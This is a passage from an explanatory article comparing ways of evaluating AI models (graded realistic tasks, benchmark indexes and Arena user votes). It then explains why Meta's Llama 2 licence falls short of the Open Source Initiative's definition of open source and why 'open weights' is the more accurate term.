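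In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 65% each. The index also put them close together, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Only the graded work showed that the leaders still missed about a third of what Epoch's marking scheme required.

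This supports Edwards' view that benchmarks leave out something important, but it doesn't support user votes, because it involved no voting. Epoch's graders knew the job and could check the finished work, whereas an Arena visitor may know nothing about the subject of an answer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* had argued earlier for this kind of "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks". Like vibemarking, it relies on a person's judgement instead of an answer key, but the two differ in how much that person knows.

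The result also depends on which tasks the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poorly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. The best model for a law firm may not be the best for a research group, and neither an overall index nor an overall vote can show which model suits each.

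### Llama and "open source"

The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* was partly about how much of the Arena's data went to open models. Arena said 40.9% and accused the researchers of putting it at 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues estimated that 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data. They counted separately another 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and estimated their share at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Llama is an open-weight model, and people had been arguing about what to call it since July 2023.

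Meta announced Llama 2 as open source on 18 July 2023. The licence allowed commercial use, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that the threshold would apply to Snapchat, which had reached 750 million, and probably TikTok. The licence also banned using Llama 2 to improve any other language model. This ban mattered to far more developers than the user limit, since almost none had that many users.

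The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to the licence in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavour (point 6). The licence's user limit broke point 5, and its list of banned uses broke point 6 because it covered areas such as critical infrastructure and controlled substances, where a model could also do good. OSI accepted that Meta might want to keep Llama from its competitors, but said that doing so meant the licence was not open source.

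Robison's headline used "open-source" but also warned about the fine print, a fair compromise for a general reader. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told her that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but far more open than other leading models of recent years. Outside accounts of Edwards' work do not show which term he used for Llama 2 that week, so his choice cannot be compared with OSI's objection.

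He did cover the argument a year later, when his August 2024 article *Debate over "open source AI" term brings new push to formalize definition* reported on version 0.0.9 of OSI's proposed definition. Under that draft, which Willison quotes, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must release the code and the weights under approved licences, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to release the data itself.

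Willison was disappointed by the exemption for training data but thought it pragmatic. Every leading open-weight model was trained on web pages or other material that its developer could not freely republish, so no popular model would have met a stricter definition. OSI gave a different reason for the exemption: people who want to modify a model start from its weights, which already contain what it learned from the data.

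Llama 2's licence would fail even this more lenient test, since it restricts who may use the model and for what. "Open weights" is an accurate term for the model because developers can download the parameters and run them on their own machines, but they need to check the licence before using them commercially.
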